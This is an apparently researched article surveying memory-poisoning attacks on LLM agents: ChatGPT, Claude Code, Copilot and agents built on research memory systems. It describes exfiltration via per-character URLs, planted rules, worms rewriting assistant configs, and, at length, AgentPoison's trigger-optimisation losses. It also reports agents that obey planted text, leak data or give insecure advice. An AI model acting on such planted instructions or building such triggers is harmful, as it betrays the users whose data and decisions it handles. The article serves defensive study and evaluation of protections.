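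By the time Radware, another security company, reported *ZombieAgent* to OpenAI in September 2025, ChatGPT had two further barriers. It could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail. It also could not open an attacker's web address stored in its memory. Radware found that the first barrier still let ChatGPT use a connector after reading its memory.

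In the demonstration, a user shared a file with ChatGPT, and hidden instructions in the file saved two rules to the assistant's memory. One made the assistant read and follow a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Because the memory only pointed to an email, the attacker could presumably have changed the instructions later by sending another one. ChatGPT already refused to add data to web addresses, so Radware supplied a list of ready-made addresses, each representing one character, and the assistant spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order.

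Radware also used the access to alter a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the report. Radware does not say what the fix changed.

These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not give the number of attempts, and Rehberger and Unit 42 give no success rates. Rehberger mentions that the text used against ChatGPT stopped working in July 2024 and had to be replaced, so a working example may have come after many failed attempts.

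### MemoryTrap on Claude Code

In 2026 Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack that uses a software package to tamper with the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer asks the agent to set up an unfamiliar project, the agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the developer approves. Packages can run scripts during installation, which is a long-known risk. The attacker's script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine and adds a command that runs before each message the user sends. If the user has turned automatic memory off, the script causes it to be turned back on at every launch.

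Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each response with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied every time. Cisco then planted insecure practices, worded as project requirements. When the researchers asked where to keep an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a service), Claude recommended writing it into the team's shared source code. It advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

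The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, which holds the model's highest-priority standing instructions. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it regards the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, so scripts running under that account may change settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking what they install.

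Anthropic's position has some merit, because a script with this much access could steal the key directly. But the poisoned memory also makes the assistant keep giving bad advice in unrelated projects, long after the installation. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software-security foundation OWASP, one of the discoverers calls the change the right fix for the attack path they found. The change lowers the authority of the memory files but does not stop a script from writing to them.

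Text in those files remained a problem. Daniel Vaughan (2026), summarising the July study of Claude Code and Codex by Gadgil and colleagues, writes that planted text succeeded more often than outside content. The most capable models refused to follow it but left it in place for the next session.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The largest body of evidence from real use comes from Microsoft (2026), a February report on what the company calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of them a seller of security products, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

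A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source. Some versions add whole passages of advertising copy. Free tools generate these buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

A rule that only the user may order a write to memory would stop many of the other attacks, but this one gets around it. The text arrives in the user's own message box, so the assistant has no obvious sign that somebody else wrote it. The user did click the button, but asked only for a summary.

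Microsoft illustrates the result with a fictional website, which appears among an assistant's saved memories after one click. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on a recommended cryptocurrency platform, are also invented. The figures count attempts. They do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft does provide search queries that organisations can use to find out who clicked. The true number of companies is probably higher, because email is only one place where such links appear.

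Microsoft says it has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It also says effectiveness varies between assistants and over time, but gives no figures.

### A worm in coding assistants' settings

Criminals have used a closely related technique. In July 2026, the security company Tenable published *Your AI agent's config is now the payload*, an analysis of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public collections of software packages and steals login details. The worm searches a developer's machine for the settings of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and changes them.

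For assistants that can run a command at the start of each session, the worm adds a command that runs its code. The language model has no part in this, so it is ordinary malware that uses an AI tool's settings. For assistants that read a file of written rules, the worm inserts an instruction to run its code without telling the user. This method is much closer to memory poisoning, because the model reads the planted text in later sessions and treats it as legitimate guidance. However, developers normally write these rule files, while an agent writes its own memory.

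Tenable recommends reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to program code, and comparing the files with known good copies before an assistant runs. A newer wave followed on 4 August 2026, when someone took over the account behind the keyv family of packages, according to WorkOS. This version of the worm adds its settings to every project branch it can reach, so other developers run it when they open the project in a common code editor or start Claude Code there.

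### Spread between users and agents

The worm is the clearest case outside a laboratory of planted material passing from one person's assistant to another's. It spreads through shared project files, and there is less evidence of similar spread through memory itself.

Idan Habler, one of MemoryTrap's discoverers, said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory rarely stays isolated and might reach another user's chat or a sub-agent (a helper to which the main agent hands part of a task). Cisco's own account shows the poisoned memory reaching other projects and sessions on one machine, but it doesn't test spread to other users or sub-agents, and it mentions spread to team members only as a possible consequence. Radware described an attack that spreads from person to person without using long-term memory. In that attack, ChatGPT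 hands over addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server emails each of them.

In April 2026 Unit 42 reported that the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, creates overly broad permissions. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* summarises the finding: any agent could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. An attacker would first have to control one of them. Amazon answered that nobody should use these automatically created permissions in a production system, but it is unknown how many customers do.

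Laboratory studies rarely include connections of this kind. MINJA passed false records between users, but only through a store they already shared. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a planted text through as many as 60 consecutive tasks, using five open-source memory systems and simulated email, travel, banking and chat services. They counted how often the text came back and changed an action. Gadgil and colleagues made similar measurements on Claude Code and Codex, starting with text already in the memory files. The discoverers' accounts of the other commercial cases give no comparable counts, but they describe routes that such a benchmark leaves out, including an installation script, a summary button and a badly set permission.

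### How common real attacks are

In November 2026 David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations had come from researchers. O'Flaherty (2026) quotes this in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* as an expert's judgement, without supporting data.

Microsoft described the technique as already widespread, but stressed that every case it found involved a real company and not hackers or scammers. Businesses try to plant favourable memories on a noticeable scale, while criminals have seldom been caught doing so. The worm is an exception to this only if rule files count as memory.

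Some reports blur these distinctions. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, but that is the number of prompts Microsoft reported. In August 2026, the press covered a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page leads an assistant to recommend a fake travel agency a month later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presents this as a threat model. It reports that researchers have demonstrated such poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but that its success in realistic deployments remains understudied.

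Hidden instructions are easy to find on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected examples including jokes, protests against AI companies' data collection, a request for a favourable review and a command to delete a computer's files. An assistant with memory could encounter such text during ordinary browsing, but most of these instructions are meant to have an immediate effect, so their number is weak evidence of how often people try to plant lasting records.

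Few criminal cases are known, but that is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A false preference looks like a genuine one in a list of saved memories, so victims may never notice it. A better estimate would require assistant providers to search their users' stored memories for planted text and publish what they find. Microsoft counted links but did not search stored memories.

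## Checking records before they are stored

The earliest chance to stop a false record comes just before the agent saves it. Dash and colleagues found that agents usually run no check at that point, and that filters built for prompt injection miss most false facts. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) set the minimum standard that the software should authenticate the source of every record and confirm that the source is allowed to write it. Researchers have built some defences that judge a record by its text and others that judge it by its source.

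### GhostWriter

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested how easily an outsider can plant records in an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. Their attack, GhostWriter, works because such assistants save something from every message they process. Depending on its design, an assistant may save the full text, a summary, extracted facts or a sequence of steps that worked.

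The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email, which reaches the agent as output from its email tool. In one scenario, a message about a client account mentions a new colleague who handles records and asks the user to copy her in on proposals. The agent saves this to memory. When the user later asks it to send a proposal, it retrieves the record and copies in the attacker. To make retrieval more likely, the attacker sorts a public collection of emails by topic and rewrites the message until its embedding is close to the topic of the expected request. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedder the agent uses.

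Torres and colleagues attacked five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), testing each with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each memory already held 32 events from a simulated work week. Over 16 scenarios, run five times each, insertion success averaged 98%. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform messages before saving them, lost some of the attacker's content. Retrieval success averaged about 94% with the GPT and DeepSeek models, but was as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama.

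Action success averaged about 60%. It was lowest for ExpeL, at 28–63%, which Torres and colleagues attribute to ExpeL treating memories as past examples rather than established facts. A store built from 32 events contains few records that could be retrieved instead of a false one, so a false record may be harder to retrieve in an assistant with years of email.

PromptArmor, an existing filter, detected 85% of the messages that gave orders when running on a GPT model, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Another existing filter, DataFilter, detected none of either kind.

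### Scoring risk

As a defence, Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which has three alternative policies for saving records. In the simplest, a language model acting as a judge decides whether a record is likely to be useful. In the middle policy, the judge gives four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

The usefulness score $U$ combines future relevance $u$ and reliability $r$. The vulnerability score $V$ depends on the content type $t$ (1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details, 0 for a fact) and its origin $o$ (1 for the user, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender). The code saves the record if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

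This separates facts from instructions, but the weights leave large gaps in the check. The code blocks an instruction from an untrusted sender, which has a $V$ of 0.8. It allows the same instruction from a client, which scores 0.5, and a false email address from an untrusted sender, which scores only 0.08.

In the strictest policy, the judge scores seven items, including whether the record could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A poor score on the first item alone blocks the record. The code combines the other six scores, and a second judge then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first judge. The table shows how many GhostWriter records got through when the attack used polite messages, which are harder to detect. A-MAC is an existing filter that checks records only for usefulness.

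| Policy | Poisoned records admitted |
|---|---|
| A-MAC | 84% on average |
| AM-Sentry, simplest | Almost all with Gemini, about 97% with GPT, about 80% with DeepSeek |
| AM-Sentry, middle | 70–84% with Gemini, 71% at best with GPT |
| AM-Sentry, strictest | 15% on average with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; 77% with Llama |

Adding a second check at retrieval brought the strictest policy's end-to-end attack success below 12% with every model except Llama, where it averaged 20%.

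To test how much AM-Sentry harmed normal performance, Torres and colleagues asked the agents about the simulated week and gave them tasks based on it. They did not count how many useful memories it blocked. With most models, the agreement between A-Mem's answers and the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the strictest policy or the retrieval check. Tool use barely declined. Performance fell more with Llama, which blocked both legitimate and harmful records under the simplest policy, and ExpeL's performance tended to fall as the policies became stricter. AM-Sentry could also block a useful record without affecting these results if no test question needed it.

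The 15% figure applies to attackers who do not know about the defence. An attacker who knew the checklist could write messages designed to pass it. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights by intuition.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly good records

Poisoned records are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 candidate records, of which 10 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The filter would stop 9 poisoned records, let 1 through and block about 200 good ones ($0.02 \times 9{,}990$). Only about 1 in 23 blocked records would be poisoned.

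On average, one of the ten records gets past the filter. If the filter has a 90% chance of catching each record independently, it catches all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and an attacker who can send more emails can keep trying.

A single malicious record that passes the checks can matter because the search can retrieve it whenever its subject comes up, however many good records about other subjects are stored. If it contains a false payment address, one retrieval could be enough to send money to the attacker.

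The assumed 2% is higher than some measured rates. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran several defences on conversations without attacks. A language model that classified each turn as suspicious or harmless blocked 9 of 2,250 turns, or 0.4%, and added 1.5% to the agent's token use. A simpler filter that looked for typical injection phrases blocked none. At the language model's 0.4% rate, the filter in the example would block about 40 good records instead of 200.

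Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from any defence, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the language-model filter, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because blocking one turn also changes which memories the agent extracts from later turns. The test conversations contained only turns that the software treated as the user's own. Business email contains many requests from other people, so the defences might raise more false alarms on it.

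### False facts with nothing suspicious in them

A filter's catch rate can also fall to zero if the attacker chooses a different kind of falsehood. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a filter that checks a record's format, looks for passwords and other secrets, matches known injection patterns and has a language model check untrusted text. It caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. But it refused none of the 360 plain false statements about the user that a model wrote for the test, such as a claim that the user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20.

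False statements made up 1.2% of the store, yet they reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. A false record ranked first in the search for every question. Karunanidhi argues that better training would not fix this, because a filter cannot detect a false statement without an outside source to check it against.

AM-Sentry's better results are consistent with this argument, because GhostWriter's messages involved visible risks, such as sending documents to a new address, and the judge also took the sender into account. A record with the wrong number of playlists poses no such risk. Comparing new records with old ones might reveal a conflict, but genuine updates also conflict with old records, as when a meeting moves to another day.

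In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) found that no cut-off score let a content filter stop every attack without blocking legitimate actions. A language model scored each item from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the software blocked it. At a cut-off that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of disguised attacks succeeded. A cut-off that reduced this to 3.7% allowed only a third of legitimate actions.

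### Carrying provenance through summaries

With provenance labeling, the software labels each record by the channel its content came through, such as the user's own message, an authenticated tool or an outside web page. The label doesn't depend on the wording, so an attacker can't improve it by sounding convincing. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that trust scores inferred from the text reward confident-sounding falsehoods. It recommends using the lower of the text-based score and a score based on provenance.

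The label has to survive when the agent rewrites the text. Louck describes three ways to lose it, which the paper calls laundering:

- The agent summarises a web page, and the summary looks like its own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied.
- The attacker plants several records that agree, so that they seem to confirm one another.

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, labels anything derived from untrusted material as untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. Repeating a record does not make it more trusted. TMA-NM allows an action based on an untrusted value, such as a payment to an account number from an email, only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that particular action.

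*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses a more selective method. When the agent writes a new record, the software notes which retrieved records influenced it and estimates how strongly. The new record inherits the untrusted label only from records whose estimated influence is above a chosen threshold, so a web page that barely affected a summary need not make the summary untrusted.

These estimates can weaken over a chain of summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, so the fifth has a strength of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.30, the label would remain after one summary but be lost by the fifth, so Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of that length.

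Louck compared several defences on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, direct attacks led to a harmful action in 84% of runs and laundered attacks in 68%. Scoring the text stopped direct attacks but had no effect on laundered ones. A defence modelled on MemLineage also stopped direct attacks and reduced the success rate of laundered ones to 47%. It failed when it could not establish a record's ancestry and treated the record as trusted. TMA-NM stopped all the attacks and still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

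TMA-NM gets a perfect score because its rule blocks any consequential action that depends on an unconfirmed untrusted value. This protection holds only if the software assigns the labels correctly, and a compromised tool with a trusted label could defeat it. Untrusted records can still distort the agent's answers, so the rule would not stop an assistant from giving the wrong number of playlists. Its main drawback is that users have to approve legitimate requests that rely on a single outside source.

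Ouyang and Hou report no successful attacks on MemLineage, but their main test used a scripted attacker and no real language model. The test shows that the mechanism works when the estimates of influence are good enough. Louck tested what happens when those estimates are inadequate.

Provenance labels don't show whether a record is true, and treating every outside record as suspect can reduce accuracy. When Karunanidhi stored the genuine answers as untrusted and strongly favoured trusted records in the search, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% with no attack.

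### Claims, quarantine and permission to write

Another approach is to store an outside statement as a claim attributed to its source. The record would then read "a supplier wrote that its bank details have changed" instead of "the supplier's bank details have changed". In *Ground Truth First* (2026), an agent with such a store repeated none of the planted claims as fact in 42 trials covering 14 questions. But the attribution must be kept when the record is rewritten. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the agent's notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

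Quarantine keeps doubtful records out of normal memory until something confirms them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a separate area for untrusted records. Software outside the model can promote them to trusted memory, but only as structured entries with little authority over the agent. This blocks attacks that depend on free-form instructions, though a false value in a permitted field might still get through. It also prevents trusted memory from holding detailed notes in free text.

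A person can also decide whether to store a record. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before the system freezes them for use. This can catch false facts if the reviewer knows the truth or can look it up. But at the rates in the example above, reviewers would see more than twenty good records for every poisoned one, and might start approving records out of habit.

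The security of a confirmation step also depends on what the user confirms. The delayed attack on Gemini succeeded because the assistant treated an ordinary reply as permission to save something. PerMIT, another system in the survey, has the user confirm an exact value for use with a particular tool. TMA-NM ties each approval to one action, including its recipient and amount, and the approval expires after one use.

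Restricting who may write helps against outsiders and against other users of a shared store. In Karunanidhi's system, writers cannot give a record a higher trust level than their own. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that also scores each writing agent by its past behaviour. In a test where an agent behaved well and then began adding contradictory records, its trust score fell by 72%. Such a score falls only after bad records have arrived. Write permissions also don't stop attacks like GhostWriter, in which the attacker influences what an authorised agent saves.

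### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code computed from a record and a secret key. If anyone changes the record without the key, the code no longer matches. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), software outside the model checks every stored record and drops any without a valid signature. This stops the kind of attacker AgentPoison assumes, one who edits the store directly. It does not stop false content that reaches the model through a tool, unless the software checks that channel too.

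Signatures also fail when an authorised program signs a false record. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested an attacker who had taken over a plug-in with permission to write to memory. The plug-in added notes implying that a required safety check had already happened, so that the agent would skip it. With signatures in place, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as with no defence. These models date from 2024, but the false notes would still pass the signature check with newer ones.

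A filter that looked for suspicious wording did no better against reworded notes, and it made the agent lose about a third of its legitimate work. Genuine records of completed checks use much the same words as forged ones.

Rahman and Kim's own defence, PoEM, keeps a separate, protected log that only the safety-checking code can write to. The agent may skip a check only if the log shows that the check was already done for that item. PoEM blocked all 900 attempts that used reworded notes, and it did not block any legitimate work. It protects only the decisions that developers connect to the log, and a logged check never expires unless they set an expiry date.

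Even an accurate record can lead a planner to drive unsafely. A signed driving log can prove which car recorded a scene and which path it followed, but not that the path was safe. If DiLu signed its records, for example, its record of a risky manoeuvre that happened to avoid a crash would have a valid signature. So would a false description of the road, if an attacker had fooled the car's sensors. Judging the manoeuvre would require evidence that the log may not contain, such as how close the car came to hitting something.

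## How an attacker controls which records are retrieved

A planted record has no effect until the agent retrieves it, and an agent may fetch only a handful of records from a store of thousands for each task. Even a false record that has passed every check must therefore outrank the genuine ones at the right moment. The attacker can add a trigger that moves the agent's query close to the planted records, or write the records so that they are already close to likely user queries.

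### A worked example with seven records

Suppose that embeddings had only two entries. Each one could be drawn as an arrow on a page, and the similarity between two texts would be the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A store holds four genuine records, with keys at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and three poisoned ones, with keys at 88, 90 and 92 degrees. The agent retrieves the three most similar records ($k = 3$).

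| Query | Retrieved keys, with similarity | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12° (no trigger) | 10° (0.999), 20° (0.990), 0° (0.978) | 0 of 3 |
| 50° (weak trigger) | 30° (0.940), 20° (0.866), 88° (0.788) | 1 of 3 |
| 90° (strong trigger) | 90° (1.000), 88° (0.999), 92° (0.999) | 3 of 3 |

The ordinary query at 12 degrees retrieves only genuine records, because the nearest poisoned key has a similarity of 0.24. A trigger that moves the query to 90 degrees retrieves all three poisoned records, and the closest genuine record has a similarity of only 0.5. A weaker trigger that moves the query to 50 degrees retrieves one poisoned record and two genuine ones. This would be a failed retrieval by Chen and colleagues' measure, which requires every retrieved record to be poisoned, but the planner's input would still include the poisoned record.

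Adding another million genuine records between 0 and 30 degrees would not protect the triggered query, because none of them would be near 90 degrees. The share of poisoned records in a store is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Protection comes from genuine records in the region where the trigger moves the query, and an attacker will look for a region that has none. A larger $k$ helps a little, since with $k = 5$ the triggered query would also retrieve two genuine records.

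### How AgentPoison finds a trigger

Chen and colleagues published AgentPoison in July 2024. Their attacker needs write access to the store, knowledge of the embedder, and a way to get the trigger into later input. The attacker also needs a sample of ordinary queries and approximate knowledge of where the genuine keys lie in the embedding space.

Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the sample queries, $x$ the trigger, and $q_j \oplus x$ a query with the trigger inserted. The attack searches for a trigger that solves

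$$\min_x \; L_{\text{uni}}(x) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x) \le \eta_{\text{coh}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight and the two $\eta$ values are limits that the attacker chooses.

The uniqueness loss $L_{\text{uni}}$ pushes triggered queries away from everything already in the store. The attacker groups the genuine keys into $N$ clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and computes

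$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert E(q_j \oplus x) - c_i \rVert$$

This is the average distance between triggered queries and cluster centres. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as this distance grows. In the example above, this term moves the query from 12 degrees to 90.

The compactness loss $L_{\text{cpt}}$ keeps the triggered queries together:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert E(q_j \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert$$

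Here $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the triggered queries. With this term, queries that start at 5, 12 and 28 degrees all end up near 90. Without it they might scatter, and the attacker would need poisoned records wherever they landed. The keys of the poisoned records are ordinary queries with the trigger inserted, so they fall into the same cluster.

The target loss $L_{\text{tar}}$ concerns what happens after retrieval. It is low when the model is likely to choose the attacker's action $a_m$, given the triggered query and the records $R_j$ that the query brings back:

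$$L_{\text{tar}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(a_m \mid q_j \oplus x, R_j)$$

An attacker who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate them by running the model many times. Chen and colleagues set $\eta_{\text{tar}}$, the upper limit on the loss, to 0.8. As written, the loss is never above zero, so this limit would exclude nothing. They presumably mean that the average probability must be at least 0.8.

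The coherence loss $L_{\text{coh}}$ keeps the triggered query readable, so that filters for garbled text are less likely to catch it. For a triggered query with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$L_{\text{coh}}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where the probabilities come from GPT-2, a small and old language model.

A trigger consists of separate tokens, so the attacker cannot adjust it smoothly. The attacker starts with several short phrases a language model suggests as relevant to the agent's task. In each round, the attacker picks one token and uses the gradient of the first two losses to estimate which replacements would lower them. The attacker then drops replacements that read badly or make the target action less likely, and keeps the best few versions for the next round.

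Chen and colleagues poisoned the driving records by inserting a trigger phrase into descriptions of genuine scenes in which the correct action was already to stop. When the planner retrieves several of these records, each pairs the phrase with a stop, so the planner may treat the phrase as a reason to stop. Checking whether each action suited its scene would not reveal the poisoning, because every action was correct.

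### Results on Agent-Driver

Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among the 23,000 in Agent-Driver's memory, less than 0.1% of the total. They used a six-token trigger and 250 test scenes, and the target action was a sudden stop. They ran GPT-3.5 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, each with two embedders. One embedder was trained contrastively, to place matching texts close together and others far apart, and the other was trained end to end with the language model that uses its results. These models are several generations old, so the figures below are historical.

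| Model and embedder | Retrieval success | Action success | Outcome success | Accuracy without trigger: clean store → poisoned store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.6% → 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 59.6% | 92.7% → 92.0% |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 54.7% | 83.6% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 83.0% → 82.4% |

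In every set-up, the poisoned records changed accuracy on scenes without the trigger by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tested the planner on ordinary drives would probably notice nothing.

Chen and colleagues also removed one loss at a time, using GPT-3.5 with the contrastive embedder. Retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% without the uniqueness loss and to 63.0% without the compactness loss. Removing the target loss lowered action success from 68.5% to 61.8% and barely affected retrieval. Removing the coherence loss made the attack slightly more successful but raised the query's perplexity from 14.8 to 36.6. Higher perplexity means that a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

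They report an average retrieval success of 62.0% with one poisoned record in the store. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that every retrieved record must be poisoned, because a single record can satisfy that rule only if the agent retrieves one record at a time.

### The claim of 80% success

The conference abstract of *AgentPoison* (2024) reports an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each of three agents: Agent-Driver, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent. The full results support this figure only for some measures and agents. Averaged over all set-ups, retrieval success was 81.2%, action success 59.4% and outcome success 62.6%. Retrieval success averaged only about 64% on the question-answering agent. Outcome success averaged below 80% on every agent, including 57.5% on Agent-Driver.

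Even that lower figure is difficult to interpret, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often the same outcome occurs without an attack. The question-answering results suggest that this baseline can be high. The attack there was meant to cause a wrong or unhelpful answer, but the agent already answered between 33% and 53% of questions incorrectly with a clean store. The attack raised the failure rate to between 59% and 73%, an increase of about 20 to 30 percentage points in each set-up.

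In the driving test, GCG seldom got its records retrieved but still did fairly well on outcomes. GCG is an older method that searches for a string of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder, its retrieval success was 18.5% and its outcome success was 37.8%, so at least half of its outcome successes must have come from scenes in which the planner did not retrieve a fully poisoned set. Across all four set-ups, its retrieval success ranged from 12.5% to 32.1% and its outcome success from 37.3% to 42.5%.

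One likely cause is that the search returned a mixture of poisoned and genuine records, as with the query at 50 degrees. Agent-Driver's language model may then have picked the poisoned scene. GCG's string may also have disrupted the planner directly. Chen and colleagues tuned it to make the target action more likely, and it reads as gibberish, which could disrupt the later reasoning even if every retrieved record were genuine.

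Ordinary planning errors could also account for some of the deviations credited to AgentPoison, but probably not most. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rephrase each query before the planner used it, GCG's outcome success fell to 13.2%. If the planner strayed too far from the human path in 38% of scenes anyway, rephrasing should have left the rate near 38%. Without an attack, the planner therefore probably strays that far in no more than about 13% of scenes, assuming rephrasing did not itself improve the plans.

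This open-loop metric measures deviation from the recorded path, which does not necessarily lead to a crash. It would count a sudden stop in full whether the road was empty, where the stop might harm nobody, or a lorry was close behind, where it could cause a collision.

The measure also missed many of the stops. With Llama 3 and the contrastive embedder, the planner retrieved only poisoned records and chose the sudden stop in about 74% of scenes (78.0% of 94.7%), but only 54.7% of paths strayed beyond the limit. When the planner chose to stop but the path stayed within the limit, the human driver may also have been slowing down, or the part of the planner that writes the path may not have carried out the stop.

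### Filters, rewording and unknown embedders

AgentPoison's readable triggers got past two common defences against strange input. Its outcome success was 47.2% when a filter removed queries with high perplexity, compared with 4.6% for GCG, and 50.0% when a language model rephrased the whole query. Inserting three random letters into the trigger disrupted retrieval more, lowering the retrieval success rate to 46.9%, because a few letters can change several tokens.

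In later tests by Wang and colleagues, rewording stopped AgentPoison entirely, probably because they also reworded the stored records, which Chen and colleagues had not done. Rewording both the records and the query makes a stored trigger less likely to match the one in the query. Wang and colleagues also screened records with a perplexity filter before storage. The filter stopped AgentPoison completely at its two strictest settings, but the attack still succeeded 39% of the time at the loosest.

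An attacker who does not know the agent's embedder can design the trigger on a different one. Chen and colleagues tested this with five openly available embedders and one from OpenAI that was accessible only through its API. The triggers generally transferred, especially between embedders with similar training. Chen and colleagues suggest that a region far from ordinary text in one embedder is likely to be unusual in another trained on similar data.

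Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on eight embedders, using the trigger from their own attack, MemPoison. It worked across many pairs of embedders, though less well when the target was aMPNet. To find out why, they measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts. Some embedders gave even unrelated texts a high similarity, because their embeddings crowd into a narrow cone of directions. These embedders tended to be easier to attack. The crowding may help an attacker because a few embeddings can end up close to many others and so appear in many searches. A developer could consider this when choosing an embedder, although a trend across eight embedders is limited evidence.

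### Tests on newer models and memory systems

Wang and colleagues' tests of AgentPoison also show that its retrieval depends heavily on the memory store keeping text unchanged. With plain storage, the single planted record ranked first for 43–83% of triggered queries, depending on the assistant. The rate was 10–54% on A-Mem, which rewrites what it stores, and at most 3% on LangMem and Mem0.

LangMem stored both the trigger and the false content in 46–79% of attempts, so most of these attacks failed at retrieval, probably because it had saved the two as separate notes.

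MemPoison gets around this by tying the trigger and the content together, but it relies on the same geometry as AgentPoison. One of its losses gathers triggered texts into a tight cluster, and another keeps that cluster at least a minimum distance from genuine texts. On Mem0, the planted record ranked first for 98% of queries with a personal assistant and 95% with a financial one. Removing the clustering loss lowered those shares to 56% and 24%.

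The method also works with newer language models. Wang and colleagues used seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to answer questions on Mem0. The planted record ranked first for 91–98% of triggered queries, and the agent followed it in 82–95%. Even with 7,000 genuine records in the store, a single planted record ranked first more than 95% of the time.

*MemVenom* (2026) applies the idea to web agents that store screenshots, using a visual pattern as the trigger. As the search refines the pattern, the embeddings of screenshots that contain it move away from those of ordinary screenshots and form a separate cluster.

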